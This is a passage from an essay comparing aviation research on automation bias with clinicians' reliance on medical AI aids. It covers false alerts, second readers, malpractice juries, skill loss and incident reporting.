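In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots used to computerised cockpits. At one point an automated warning falsely indicated an engine fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that the pilots had been reminded of five other signs of a fire, yet virtually all of them shut the engine down.

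That may have been sensible. An airliner can fly on its remaining engines, but a fire can destroy it. If ignoring a real fire is 100 times as bad as a needless shutdown (an invented ratio), a pilot should shut the engine down whenever the chance of a fire is above about 1%. Doctors who give antibiotics on a doubtful sepsis alert can reason the same way.

However, the pilots' explanations don't fit such a deliberate gamble. Mosier and colleagues found that when pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. If doctors do this too, a hospital can't rely on interviews to find out why someone followed wrong advice. It needs a log of what the aid displayed and, ideally, a record of the doctor's opinion before she saw it. After the infant's death at Penda, nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen the red warnings.

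In aviation, experience gave no clear protection against automation bias, and other work by Mosier found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. Experts in medicine are also vulnerable, but experience helped the radiologists in Dratsch's study and the pathologists in Rosbach's.

One possible explanation is that radiologists and pilots gain different kinds of experience. Senior radiologists have spent most of their careers reading images without AI, so they can check its suggestions against their own judgement, while senior pilots have spent thousands of hours with warnings that were nearly always right. If so, the advantage of experienced radiologists may shrink as more of them train and work with AI from the start.

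### Attention, and the errors it does not explain

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. When other tasks compete for their attention, people look less often at the raw information behind the automation. Because the automation is usually right, skipping a check usually does no harm, and people become more willing to skip the next one. Even someone who looks at a gauge that contradicts the automation may not take in what it shows.

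Shortage of attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation in medicine, though some findings fit it. Taib's readers looked at slightly fewer points per second when the AI left a cancer unmarked, and Rosbach's pathologists gave the AI more weight when they had only ten seconds. But the pathologists abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without the time limit, and Dratsch's radiologists, who had no second task, still chose the wrong category in most cases where the suggestion was wrong.

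Alberdi (2009) argues, partly from a medical case study, that the word "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests that people are careless and need training, when they may be making errors for other reasons. An attentive radiologist can, and to some extent should, treat a missing mark as evidence.

Suppose she thinks a faint shadow has a 10% chance of being cancer, and the AI does not flag the mammogram. With the accuracy of the AI in the US comparison described earlier, which caught 74.4% of cancers and cleared 86.3% of healthy women, the chance falls to

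(0.10 × 0.256) / (0.10 × 0.256 + 0.90 × 0.863) = 3.2%.

If the AI has since deteriorated and catches only half of cancers, the correct figure is 6.0%, nearly twice as high. A radiologist who doesn't know about the change will underestimate the risk even if she pays full attention and reasons perfectly. She needs to know what share of cancers the AI currently misses, and a general course on automation bias can't tell her that. The calculation assumes that the AI detects faint cancers as well as obvious ones. It probably doesn't, so a missing mark should reassure her less than these figures imply.

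### Why a second person did not help

Skitka tested whether two people would catch more of an aid's failures than one, using 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot watched for events while solving multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind. Across the experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31%. If each member of a pair had independently missed 31% of events, both would have missed the same event only 9.5% of the time, or about 0.6 events out of six. Perhaps the co-pilots were too busy with their arithmetic, or each student relied on the other to monitor. Both also had the same aid, so its failure to report an event could mislead both.

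Breast screening programmes that use two readers have an advantage here if the second radiologist reads the mammogram without knowing what the first decided. Showing both radiologists the same AI marks could make their errors more alike, a concern that Guo's pathology trial also raised. None of the experiments described earlier compared one clinician with two who used the same aid, so the cockpit result casts doubt on using a second clinician as a safeguard but does not prove that it fails.

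Skitka also told some students that they could check the aid's directions, some that they had to, and some that people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids. Students in the last group made fewer commission errors, following 2.6 of the six wrong directions on average, compared with 3.8 for those who could check and 3.3 for those who had to. They did not make fewer omission errors. Bahner found that training that exposed people to missed alarms reduced omission errors but not commission errors, so different kinds of training may help with different errors.

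Adding the word "Verify" to every direction made no difference. A reminder that appears every time, whether or not anything is wrong, gives the user no new information. Qazi's traffic lights, by contrast, changed colour from case to case.

Language models may respond to such a prompt better than people do. When Okumura asked them to reconsider their practical advice in terms of cause and effect, their answers were properly cautious in 71.4 to 100% of cases. But the study used scenarios about management and measured whether the answers acknowledged that the evidence was weak, not whether the models corrected a medical mistake.

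### Accountability and the threat of a lawsuit

Mosier also tried to make some of the pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Similarly, in Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These associations may arise only because conscientious people both feel more responsible and check more, in which case trying to instil the feeling would achieve little.

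Medicine has little direct evidence on this. Penda ranked its clinicians by their unresolved red warnings, which made them accountable for clearing warnings rather than for checking whether the warnings were right.

Malpractice law also holds doctors accountable, and it may push them towards following the aid. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues, who presented simulated lawsuits to mock jurors. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient, and 78.7% did so when the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged. Jurors were less hostile to the radiologist when the AI had also missed the problem.

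In both cases the AI was right, so jurors had good reason to think that the radiologist had ignored a useful warning. But patients sue when they are harmed, and a woman whose radiologist rightly spared her a biopsy has no reason to sue. A radiologist who wants to protect herself from lawsuits will therefore be tempted to act on every flag. With the AI in the US comparison, that could mean recalling up to 136 healthy women per 1,000 screened, on top of the 67 or so she would recall on her own. Bernstein warns of this kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors order scans and examinations mainly to protect themselves.

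It could also delay the discovery that an aid is failing. If doctors stop rejecting advice they think is wrong, the hospital loses one of the few signs of trouble it can count.

Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. Reading the scan twice also made jurors more lenient. In a 2026 mock-jury study, nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI after one reading, compared with 53% after two. If the radiologist does the first reading before seeing the AI's output, it also leaves a record of her independent opinion, which a hospital could use both to defend her and to monitor the AI. The obstacle is that a second reading takes time, and AI is supposed to reduce the reading workload.

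Real juries hear opposing experts and deliberate, and few legal precedents exist, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts. They may still influence doctors who read about them. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a shield could make it easier for doctors to disagree with an aid, but if it also covered those who followed obviously bad advice, it would weaken one of their reasons to check the advice.

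### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The pilots also had trouble recognising when an instrument had failed, which is the skill they most need when the automation goes wrong.

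Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. But according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are commercial airliners too automated?*, a related study found that pilots using more automation had no more unrelated thoughts overall and spent more time thinking about the flight as a whole. Their minds wandered when everything was going smoothly and they did not have to do anything with the automation. UCSB, the university of one of the researchers, says that in another study, pilots who were not busy with other duties reported unrelated thoughts up to half of the time and often missed events as a result.

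The colonoscopy studies are the nearest medical comparison, but their results conflict on whether doctors lose skill. They also tested how well doctors search the bowel wall for growths, a skill closer to scanning instruments than to working out a position without a map. The pilots' results suggest that diagnostic reasoning, which chatbots take over, may be more at risk than visual search. None of the studies described here tested doctors' unaided diagnoses before and after a year with a chatbot.

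Boredom is also less likely to be the cause in a clinic. A pilot may have little to do for hours, but a family doctor with an AI scribe sees one patient after another. Her attention is more likely to go to the next patient than to wander, and either way she may leave the draft note unread.

### Which cockpit practices hospitals could copy

Pilots can often check the automation against another source within seconds. If the autopilot descends too early, the altimeter shows it. Crews can make a habit of such checks because they are quick and usually settle the question. Medicine has some equivalents. A doctor can compare a printed diagnosis of atrial fibrillation with the heart tracing, or order a CT scan when an AI marks a possible pneumothorax. Hospitals could require such a check before a treatment that is hard to reverse. But no quick check exists for a ten-year risk score or for a barely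 visible cancer that the AI didn't mark.

Airline pilots return regularly to simulators, where instructors can make equipment fail without endangering anyone. CASA (2021), Australia's aviation safety regulator, stresses in its guide for pilots that training should take account of both the strengths and the limitations of technology. Radiology and pathology could copy this simulator training fairly easily, because hospitals have old images with known diagnoses. An instructor could remove the AI's mark from an image and see whether the reader still finds the cancer.

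An instructor could use written cases to train doctors to use chatbots, but the lessons might go out of date. Pilots train for a particular type of aircraft, whose systems change slowly. If a vendor replaces its language model soon after the course, doctors will have practised on errors that the new model doesn't make. Training would have to teach ways of checking advice that work with any model, and the evidence that such training works is weak.

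Aircraft makers also can't freely change certified flight equipment between flights. Hospitals can copy part of this without waiting for new laws, by insisting that vendors announce updates and keep the old version available until the hospital has compared the two. A family doctor with a chatbot on her phone lacks the bargaining power that a large hospital has to demand this. Certification has limits in aviation as well. CASA's guide has a section on pilots who misunderstand which mode the automation is in, which can happen even when the equipment is working as designed.

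Aviation's incident reporting system is the most attractive practice to copy. In the United States, pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Parasuraman and colleagues note that as early as 1976 the system's manual had a category for complacency, defined partly as an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

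A similar reporting system for medical aids would be especially useful because many hospitals buy the same software. If three hospitals each have one odd case, each may put it down to chance, but someone who sees all three may suspect a fault. Reports would need to include the software version and a copy of what the aid displayed. They would also need legal protection, because a patient's lawyer could use a doctor's admission of following wrong advice against the doctor.

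A pilot can report a near miss because she noticed it, but doctors would seldom notice a missing reminder or a believable wrong score. Even a good reporting system therefore could not replace alert counts and random checks. In aviation, cockpit instruments do some of this checking on every flight.
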